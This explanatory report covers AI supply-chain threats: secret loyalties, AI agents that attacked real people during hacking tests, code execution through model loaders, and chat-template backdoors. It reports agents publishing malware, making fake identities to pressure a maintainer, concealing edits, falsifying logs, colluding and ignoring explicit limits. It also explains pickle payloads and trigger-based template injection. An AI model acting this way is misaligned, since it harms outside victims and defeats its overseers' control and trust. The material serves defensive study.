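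Seizing power is the most speculative motive, and the one with the largest possible consequences. A model has a secret loyalty if it works to advance one person's or group's interests while hiding this from everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people at an AI company could give its models secret loyalties, and that those models could pass the loyalties on when they help to build their successors. If governments and armies came to rely on these models, the people who secretly controlled the models could use them to seize power.

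Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived later training, which supports part of the argument. But their model only had to react to a company's name in a file path. A secretly loyal model would have to identify what would help the person it serves, in situations its makers never foresaw, and act on it without being detected in tests or everyday use. That behaviour is much harder to train, and nobody has publicly shown it in a deployed model. Grok's behaviour in May 2025 was not secret, since the topic turned up in replies about baseball and users noticed within a day.

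Seniority would matter more here than in the other cases. An intern might spoil a training run, but someone trying to instil a loyalty in a model probably needs influence over the training data, the tests and the people who might ask questions. The head of a company, or of its training team, has that influence and can order a change instead of sneaking it past a reviewer. Rules that require approval for file edits don't restrain these leaders, because they can give the approval themselves.

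## AI agents that tamper with software on their own

People chose the targets and ran the attacks described so far, including the North Korean campaign that used AI to disguise malicious packages. An AI agent can now do much of the same work without anyone choosing a target. It can open an account on a registry, publish a package, write to a maintainer and propose changes to a stranger's code. In July and August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that agents had attacked real people or organisations during hacking tests.

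In its account of the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI treats misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model as separate risks. Vetting customers may keep criminals away from a model, but it doesn't help when an honest customer's agent attacks a third party to finish its task.

### A malicious package on 15 computers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model found a document telling a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. Whoever registered the package's name would control what those developers installed. The model wrote a malicious package and set out to publish it on PyPI.

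The agent needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, but all of them failed. It eventually found a free email provider it could use, registered with PyPI and uploaded the package. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real computers had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. The agent's code stole the company's credentials, and the agent used them to get further into the company's systems.

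Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The model also ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses with its public models. Early on, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

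### Fake identities and an open-source maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, across seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

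In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the maintainers, submitted the code as a proposed change, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

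The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. Its staff discovered the activity because an agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

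The design of the test partly explains the agents' behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. OpenAI adds that AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks but hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

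### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models do this, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). Agents were given hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. A second language model simulated the output of every command, so no agent could reach a real system. Most runs began with a summary of the failed attempts, and the summary didn't suggest attacking anyone's software supply chain. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

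Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never got that far. Longer runs might have produced more attacks, because some agents were still struggling with a simulated CAPTCHA or email registration when time ran out.

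Clearer instructions made such attempts much less common. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often, it made an attempt in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs, though in those four it broke an explicit rule.

In the same ten scenarios, with the original instructions, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply always told Astra to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated.

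Astra may have attacked more often because it had noticed that its surroundings were simulated. It correctly identified some flaws in the simulation but also reported others that didn't exist. In one case, it said a 64-character file fingerprint had only 63 characters and must therefore be fake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report results for eight models on the same kind of test:

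| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to flag the exercise as a possible test of their behaviour, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The improvement may therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

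### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages through an internal package repository. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

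The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

That aim gave them no obvious reason to change a model that other people download. METR's main findings don't include an altered model or dataset, though that doesn't prove every hosted file stayed intact. One agent refused to take part after concluding that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to run code, but uploading a new malicious dataset is different from tampering with one that people already use.

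### Motives without greed or grievance

None of these agents had a financial motive or a grudge. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI says its agents acted to complete their assigned task.

Still, a false belief about being in a simulation doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues used simulated tools to recreate the moment just before it submitted the malicious code. They edited the agent's progress summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. After they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

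Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they lack details of the training and a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour.

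Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). According to TechSpot, it later conceded that its models are not "perfectly aligned". The later wording fits AISI's results better, because an open internet connection explains how an agent could reach a stranger but not why it kept attacking after learning that the stranger was real.

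The agents' focus on the task also affects which defences work. The threat of arrest is unlikely to deter an agent, and making stolen credentials less valuable won't either. But adding a sentence to the instructions, which wouldn't stop a thief, usually stopped Astra.

### Insider, outsider or tool

An agent can resemble an insider, because its operator often gives it legitimate access. OpenAI had connected its agents to the package repository that they used to exchange messages. Some agents also falsified their operator's logs to show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such changes, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. An agent that can edit a company's training code has much the same access as an engineer on the project, so the company needs similar limits on what the agent can change.

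To the GitHub maintainer, though, Mythos 5 was an outsider with no special access to the project, and it had to persuade someone to accept its code. On PyPI, it had the same access as anyone with a free account. The people it attacked could use the same defences they would use against a human, such as reading proposed code carefully and distrusting new accounts that all support the same change.

There is also a good case for calling the agent a tool, because people at Anthropic and AISI chose the task, ran the model without its usual safeguards and were responsible for the internet connection. If a badly configured program damaged someone else's server, few people would blame the program. Calling the agent an attacker could let its operator avoid responsibility. But the operators didn't choose the victims or the methods, and in four of the simulated runs Astra acted against a written instruction.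 Calling the agent a tool therefore makes clear who should answer for the damage, but it doesn't help much in predicting what the agent will do.

Whether an agent is best classed as an outsider or an insider depends on whose files are at risk. The agent was an outsider to the maintainer and PyPI's users, but a company's own agent is an insider if it can change the company's code. Either way, the people who set the agent to work remain responsible. Listing agents as a separate type is still useful because an investigator who looks only for a person with a motive may miss the cause.

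### From hacking tests to ordinary use

Astra's 29.2% comes from scenarios that AISI designed to bring out attacks on software, and AISI told the model to break into something. Anthropic's review found break-ins at real organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but those runs were also hacking tests. Neither figure shows how often a coding assistant would attack someone's software in everyday work.

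The disabled safeguards make a direct comparison harder still. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's would probably have blocked much of Astra's behaviour, but they didn't run the test with the safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left out contrary findings from independent tests. Both results could be right, because a model under pressure to solve a hacking challenge may behave differently from one doing office work.

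However, some conditions in the tests are also common outside them. Agents often work for hours from summaries of their earlier progress, with vague limits and nobody available to answer questions. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of internal traffic from models in actual use.

Practical obstacles may also have kept the figures down. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 abandoned an attack in AISI's simulation, the main reason they gave was a practical obstacle, such as trouble opening an account, rather than that the attack was wrong. More capable agents will get past more of these obstacles. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while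 GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and the safeguards were again off. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

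## How loader code can infect a machine or alter a model

Tampering with a model's files usually takes effect when a program opens them. The loader that reads them copies numbers into memory, but at several points it may also run code that came with the model. That code normally has the same access to the computer as the person who started the program.

### What happens when a program opens a model

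Suppose an engineer loads an open chat model with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. One command starts five steps:

1. The library finds the files. It looks for a copy on the engineer's machine and downloads one from the hub if there is none. Nothing from the model has run yet, but anyone who controls the model's name on the hub, or can overwrite the local copy, controls what the later steps will read.
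2. The library chooses a loader. The configuration file names the model's design, and the library usually has its own code for that design. If it doesn't, the model's repository may supply Python files, which the library runs if the engineer has allowed it.
3. The loader decodes the weights file. Some formats contain only numbers and labels. A pickle file contains instructions, and Python may run an attacker's code while following them.
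4. The loader rebuilds the objects that make up the model, such as its layers. With pickle, this happens during decoding. With other formats, code from the library or the repository does the work, and a flaw in that code can let a malicious file start other functions.
5. The loader places the weights in memory. Any outside code that has already run in the same program can still change them.

Code can also run before the first step if an attacker hijacks a release of any package the loader depends on. A hijacked release of LiteLLM, for example, included a malicious .pth file that ran whenever Python started. Some attackers bypass this sequence, as the people behind the fake OpenAI repository did by telling users to run its loader.py themselves.

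### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. Python follows them in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. Most instructions are harmless, such as those that put a number on the stack or create an empty list. But one kind imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file.

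A pickle file may need to call Python functions even when the model is harmless. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that stores a model's weights in a separate file, so the pickle file has to make Python call the function that reads them.

A pickle file can name any function. An attacker can insert a call to one that runs operating-system commands and leave the other instructions unchanged, so that the model still loads and works. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) show this in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Their inserted call only listed the files in the current folder, but it could have run any other command. They also note that PyTorch's standard way of saving models uses pickle and has the same weakness.

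A loader can't refuse all function calls, because legitimate models would stop working. The function's name isn't always enough to tell whether a call is safe. Python's built-in function getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, appears in many harmless image-recognition models from Ultralytics, but attackers can use it too.

### Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes malicious files that a suspicious account uploaded to Hugging Face. The files had the extension .pth, which is common for PyTorch models. Python's start-up files also use this extension but are unrelated. Opening one of the malicious files with PyTorch's loading function ran a command that downloaded malware for controlling the computer remotely.

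The three model files whose sizes Rapid7 lists were between 495 and 1,583 bytes, far too small to hold a useful model, so anyone expecting one would soon have noticed. The attacker may have used Hugging Face mainly as a reputable place to store malware, and PyTorch as an ordinary program that could start it. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7 examined them, and Rapid7 doesn't report any victims.

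Kellas and colleagues describe other malicious pickle files found on the site that infected the machine. These files collected information about the machine, stole credentials or gave the attacker a remote command line.

### Sleepy Pickle

In June 2024 the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* that an attacker could use the same weakness against the model itself. In this technique, called Sleepy Pickle, the attacker adds instructions to a pickle file that holds a normal model. When a program opens the file, Python rebuilds the model and then runs the added code, which alters the model in memory.

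The company tested this on GPT-2-XL, an older language model from OpenAI. The researchers first found a small weight change that would make the model output the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu, while leaving its other knowledge intact. They then added code to the model file to apply this change when the file was loaded. Such code can add less than 0.1% to the file's size. The code also checked the computer's time zone before applying the change, so an attacker could poison the model in one region and leave it normal elsewhere.

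Sleepy Pickle can also work without changing the weights. In another test, the added code replaced the function that handles users' text. The new function recorded everything users submitted and returned it all when a document contained a secret trigger word. In a third test, the replacement function put malicious links into summaries of web pages.

The attack alters the weights only in memory, so extracting the stored weights and comparing them with the originals would show no difference. Trail of Bits says the attack leaves no trace on disk, but that is true only of the altered weights. The malicious instructions are stored in the pickle file, so a hash of the whole file would not match that of a clean copy.

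An attacker can instead put the malicious instructions in another pickle file that the same program opens, so that the weights file keeps its correct hash. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 published with an extra pickle file that records the training settings. Tampering with such a file would still fail against most users, because running a model seldom requires opening its training settings.

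Trail of Bits built these attacks as demonstrations. They show that a loader can change a model's answers without changing the stored weights, but they aren't evidence that criminals have done it.

### Code that runs only with permission

Transformers doesn't run a repository's Python files unless the user sets trust_remote_code to true. Model developers ask users to do this when the library doesn't yet support their model's design.

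The option allows all the code in those files to run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that this code has the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. It could steal passwords or, like Sleepy Pickle, change the weights after loading, but without a pickle file. Unless the user has pinned one version of the repository, the option also allows any code that the owner or a hijacker publishes there later.

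Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. This probably overstates how many models need custom code to load, because the count includes any repository with certain file names. On PyTorch Hub, a smaller service that loads models from GitHub, all 26 repositories relied on their own code.

The researchers also ran four security tools, including the pickle scanners PickleScan and ModelScan, on the repositories. None reported a problem in the code that runs at loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because the tools mainly examine saved model files and don't analyse the surrounding Python. A general code checker, Bandit, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings were a common programming habit that poses little danger. Neither result measures how many repositories are malicious.

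### Weights-only loading

Since version 2.6, PyTorch has opened pickle files in weights-only mode by default. Python still follows the file's instructions, but PyTorch blocks all functions except the few needed to rebuild ordinary weights. If the file contains a call to run an operating-system command, loading stops with an error.

In tests by Kellas and colleagues, weights-only mode blocked all 84 malicious models but also rejected 95 of 252 benign ones. In a larger sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the mode couldn't load.

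Users who need such a model can add functions to the list or turn the protection off. Sometimes a library turns it off for them. Flair, a popular library for analysing text, does this in its loading function because its models need functions that aren't on the list. A user who calls that function may never learn that it turns off PyTorch's default protection.

Weights-only mode doesn't check the weights for backdoors, so a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data loads normally. The program also has to get the code for the model's layers from somewhere else. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that this only moves the risk to that code if nobody has checked its source.

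### Safetensors and other data formats

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to store models without pickle's instructions. A safetensors file holds the weights and a description of how they are arranged. It cannot call a function, so opening it shouldn't run an attacker's code unless the program that reads it has a flaw. The company also released a tool that automatically converts PyTorch models to safetensors, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025).

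Safetensors protects only the step where the loader decodes the weights. An engineer can load a safetensors file and still set trust_remote_code to true, which lets the repository's Python files run. The weights themselves may also be harmful. Many developers leave the old pickle file in the repository after converting it, so a program that still requests that file gets no protection from the conversion.

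Other formats also avoid pickle but store the whole model, including its design. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in two such systems, Keras and Skops, and each let a malicious model run code when it was loaded. Both systems describe the model in JSON, a plain-text data format. In one attack on Keras, the file named a Python function unrelated to neural networks, and Keras ran it as though it were a layer. The developers have fixed all six, but the findings show that a data file can be dangerous if the loader turns its contents into function calls.

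Keras advertised a "safe mode" option. In a survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, average comfort with loading someone else's model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on. Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on it for that level of protection.

### ShadowPickle

An allowed function is safe only if the software behind its name is genuine. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) exploits this by splitting an attack between a model file and a separate piece of software. The model file names a function, which Python looks up in the software on the victim's machine. Scanning only the model file therefore can't reveal what the function will do there.

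All three variants of the attack require the victim to install a package or download an extra file as well as the model. Two also require the victim to turn off weights-only loading. The third doesn't, because the attacker's package replaces a standard Python component that PyTorch allows. In that variant, weights-only loading stopped only 39 of 1,000 malicious models. Five open-source tools, including weights-only loading, missed about half of the attacks across all three variants.

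An attacker who can persuade someone to install a malicious package often doesn't need a model file. Splitting the attack into parts mainly makes it harder to recognise, as Socket suspected was the case with the two-part Hades packages. Instructions to install extra packages might not look suspicious, but they are uncommon. Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 files listing required packages in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

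### How many popular models still use pickle

Two recent studies found pickle models in very different shares of Hugging Face repositories. Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of all repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar download threshold but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%.

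Pickle use probably hasn't fallen that far in a year. The earlier figure includes old models that people still download, while the later one covers only new models. Kellas and colleagues also identified pickle files by extension, whereas Qin and colleagues checked the doubtful cases and excluded 580 files that didn't need pickle. Still, the 9.3% suggests most people who publish popular new models now choose other formats.

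Some of the remaining pickle files are widely downloaded. The most popular one in the newer group, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. IBM and NVIDIA also published popular pickle models. A user who refuses every pickle file would therefore be unable to use some models from well-known companies.

### How well pickle scanners work

A scanner examines a model file before anyone uses it and reports suspicious contents. Most scanners check the functions named in the file against a list of dangerous or permitted ones. ModelTracer instead opens the file and monitors what it does, which is safe only on an isolated machine. Qin and colleagues built DITTO, which traces how the file would use each suspicious function without running the file, then uses a language model to assess the result.

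| Scanner | Test by | Malicious models missed | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% |

The figures from Qin and colleagues count only the models that each scanner could examine. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all failed to open seven malicious examples, so PickleScan's 0% overstates how well it performed. ModelScan couldn't examine about a fifth of the 1,051 models in the test.

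False alarms matter because most models are harmless. At the rate in the table, PickleScan would flag about 287 of every 1,000 harmless models, and a team that had to investigate every warning might soon start ignoring them. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, and its labels also raise false alarms. The site marked 21 of the popular new models that Qin and colleagues studied as "unsafe", but the researchers found nothing malicious in any of them.

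DITTO's results need independent confirmation because its developers assembled the test themselves. The results also depend on which language model DITTO uses. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models.

A "Safe" label can also mean that no scanner supported the file's format. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two malicious models in the Skops format. None of the site's scanners supported it, and Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe".

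### Which attackers can use each point of entry

| Point of entry | What the attacker has to control | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the files | The model's name on the hub, or the user's local copy | Hijackers of names and accounts; insiders and AI agents that can write to the storage |
| The loader's own code | A package that the loader uses, or the company's loading program | Hijackers of packages; look-alike publishers, if someone installs the wrong package; insiders and agents that can edit the program |
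| Repository code | Python files in the repository, and a user who permits them | Look-alike publishers, hijackers, and insiders or agents at the model's developer |
| Pickle instructions | Any pickle file that the program opens without restrictions | Look-alike publishers, hijackers, insiders and agents |
| Weights in memory | Code that has already run in the same program | Anyone who has used one of the other entry points |

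The table omits outsiders who poison training data because text on a web page doesn't run when a loader opens the finished model. These outsiders could still run code during training if a developer loaded a dataset they had published in pickle format or with its own loading script.

Checkpoints are a convenient place for an insider to hide pickle instructions, because a team may turn off weights-only loading to restore the full training state, especially if it trusts its own files.

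An insider who can edit the loading program doesn't need a malicious model file. A few added lines could change some of the weights each time the service starts, and the file on disk would still match its published hash.

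## How configuration files, tokenizers and chat templates change what a model does

A team can still get a tampered model even if it uses a clean loader and keeps its weights in a format that can't run code. The loader also reads settings that determine which parts it builds, how it converts text to numbers and back, and what text it gives the model. Someone who edits these settings can change a model's answers without touching its weights.

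### Settings that name code to run

Many AI projects manage their configuration files with Hydra, an open-source library from Meta that can build parts of a program from the settings. The configuration file names a piece of Python code, such as a type of network layer, and lists the values to pass to it. Hydra finds the code by name and calls it, so programmers don't have to write a new loader for every design.

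Hydra will call almost any Python function named in the file, not just those that create network layers. An attacker can therefore name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply the command as an argument.

In January 2026 Unit 42 reported that three AI libraries, published by NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple, passed settings from downloaded models to Hydra, a configuration library that can call functions named in those settings. The three libraries didn't properly check the names, so loading a model with malicious settings would run the attacker's code. Storing the weights as safetensors didn't prevent this, because the malicious content was in the settings. The flaw resembles the one in Keras. The developers had fixed their libraries by the time Unit 42 published, and Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used the flaw.

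A loader can block an outsider's code by accepting only names from a short list of approved parts. An insider may still be able to do harm by picking a different approved part. Suppose a company's code contains two programs for reading training data, one that removes toxic text and one that doesn't. An insider could switch from the first to the second by changing one name in the configuration file, and all the code that runs would still be the company's own.

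Other settings change a model's answers without running any extra code. The Transformers library can read a file of generation settings that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. The file can also forbid certain tokens or make them more or less likely. An attacker could use it to make a shopping assistant avoid a competitor's name, but the rule would apply in every conversation, including those where the customer asks about that competitor.

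### A changed tokenizer

In many open models, a file called tokenizer.json holds the tokenizer's vocabulary, which pairs each piece of text with the number the model uses for it. The file can also hold rules for cleaning up input text and reassembling output text.

Suppose a bank uses a model to classify payments as suspicious or not, and the model outputs only "yes" or "no". In its vocabulary, number 500 stands for "yes" and number 900 for "no". An attacker swaps the two entries. For a payment it classifies as suspicious, the model still outputs 500, but the bank's staff now see "no".

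Asking the model to check its answer may not reveal the swap. If an employee types "You answered no, are you sure?", the altered tokenizer turns "no" into token ID 500, which the model learned as "yes". The question then matches the answer the model originally gave, so the model may well confirm it.

The swap affects the two words everywhere, so a chatbot with this tokenizer might write "yes problem" for "no problem". People chatting with it would soon notice, but a bank that uses the model for a single yes-or-no question might not. Tokenizers also tend to have separate entries for "no", "No" and "no" with a space before it, and the attacker would have to change each one.

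A rule that rewrites the output can be more precise. It could replace one web address with another and leave all other text alone. This is more dangerous with an AI agent, because the software that carries out the agent's commands reads them after the tokenizer converts them to text. Even if the model chose the correct address, the software would contact the attacker's. A log that stores only the text would show the attacker's address, so an investigator might blame the model.

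A tokenizer can only make fixed substitutions of this kind. An attacker who wants the model to do something more complicated can give it an instruction, and the chat template is a good place to hide one.

### How a chat template hides an instruction

A chat template joins the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into the text the model reads. Developers train each model on one layout, and the model performs worse if the template uses another.

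Most chat templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language for producing text. It has conditions and loops, which legitimate templates need for features such as tool use. An attacker can use the same conditions to add an instruction only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. The user doesn't see the added instruction because a chat window shows the conversation, not the text the template produces for the model.

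Pillar Security, an AI security company, described this attack in July 2025 in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. The company first demonstrated it on a single model, then worked with Fujitsu's European research laboratory to test it on others, according to Fogel (2026) in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*. This work resulted in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of the attack so far.

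They use "artifact" in a narrower sense than usual, for a pair consisting of a model's weights, θ, and its template, *T*. The template turns a conversation, *m*, into a prompt, *T*(*m*). The attacker leaves θ alone and replaces *T* with an altered template, *T*′, which contains a trigger phrase, τ, and a hidden instruction, π. The altered template follows this rule:

- If the user's latest message doesn't contain τ, then *T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*).
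- If it does contain τ, then *T*′(*m*) is π followed by *T*(*m*).

The template puts the hidden instruction first in the prompt when the trigger is present, ahead of the operator's own instructions and in the position that models learn to treat as most authoritative. Otherwise, the model receives the same prompt as before. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

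Users noticed the edit to Grok's system prompt within a day because it affected so many conversations, but a chat template can be written to add an instruction only when a particular phrase appears.

The attacker has to choose the trigger phrase in advance and doesn't need to be present when someone uses it. Fogel and colleagues therefore chose phrases that ordinary users might type, such as "please answer precisely". An attacker can also select victims through the choice of phrase, since a phrase that programmers use will activate the backdoor for programmers. One template can contain several triggers with different instructions.

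### Eighteen models with one altered file

The researchers tested 18 open models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, with about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase "please answer precisely". Testing the phrase with the clean template showed whether the phrase affects answers by itself.

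In the first experiment, the models answered 500 factual questions under each condition. The hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. Average accuracy fell from 0.896 with the clean template and no trigger to 0.148 with the altered template and the trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed accuracy by less than 0.02 on average.

| Model | Accuracy, clean template | Accuracy, altered template and trigger |
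|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.718 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.916 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.960 | 0.072 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.972 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.900 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.928 | 0.296 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.896 | 0.148 |

The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, a model with the clean template correctly answered a priest, but with the backdoor active it answered a doctor.

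In one sense the result is unsurprising, because developers train chat models to follow the operator's instructions. Here the models followed an instruction to be wrong, as they presumably would have if the operator had written it. The experiment shows that a stranger can supply such an instruction through a file the operator has probably never read.

Larger models followed the attacker's instructions more reliably. Wherever Fogel and colleagues tested several sizes from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 or Gemma 2 lines, the larger model always had lower accuracy once triggered. They suggest that better instruction-following makes a model easier to exploit, in which case better models won't solve this problem, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown cause and effect.

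In the second experiment, the hidden instruction told the model to include a web address of the attacker's choosing. No model did so unless both the trigger and the altered template were present. With both, models included the address visibly in about 90% of answers on average, inside a hidden comment in 81%, and in encoded form in 67%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model never produced the encoded form.

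The researchers then repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that run a model and serve its answers: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. The results differed little, as one would expect, because each engine processes the template before the model runs.

### Agents that follow a hidden instruction

A chatbot with a poisoned template can mislead someone, and an agent with one can also act on the hidden instruction. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this with two popular, unmodified open-source agent programs.

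The first, browser-use, lets a model operate a web browser. The researchers asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. Their template activated when the labels of a payment form appeared, so the trigger came from the web page and not from anything the user typed. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that didn't involve a purchase, it sent nothing.

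The second program, OpenHands, writes software. When the user asked it to make a web application "production ready", the hidden instruction told it to add a link to an outside script. The agent did the requested work and added the link without mentioning it. When someone opened the finished application, the script stole login data from their browser, so the poisoned template harmed people who had never downloaded the model.

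These demonstrations involved only a few runs each, so the researchers used two standard tests for agents to measure how often the attack works. In AgentDojo, agents do tasks such as banking and booking travel, and the attacker tries to make them do something else as well. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker tries to make them choose a malicious tool. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded with the altered template.

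| Model | AgentDojo, with trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 0.609 | 0.035 | 0.830 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.689 | 0.150 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.192 | 0.070 | 0.158 |

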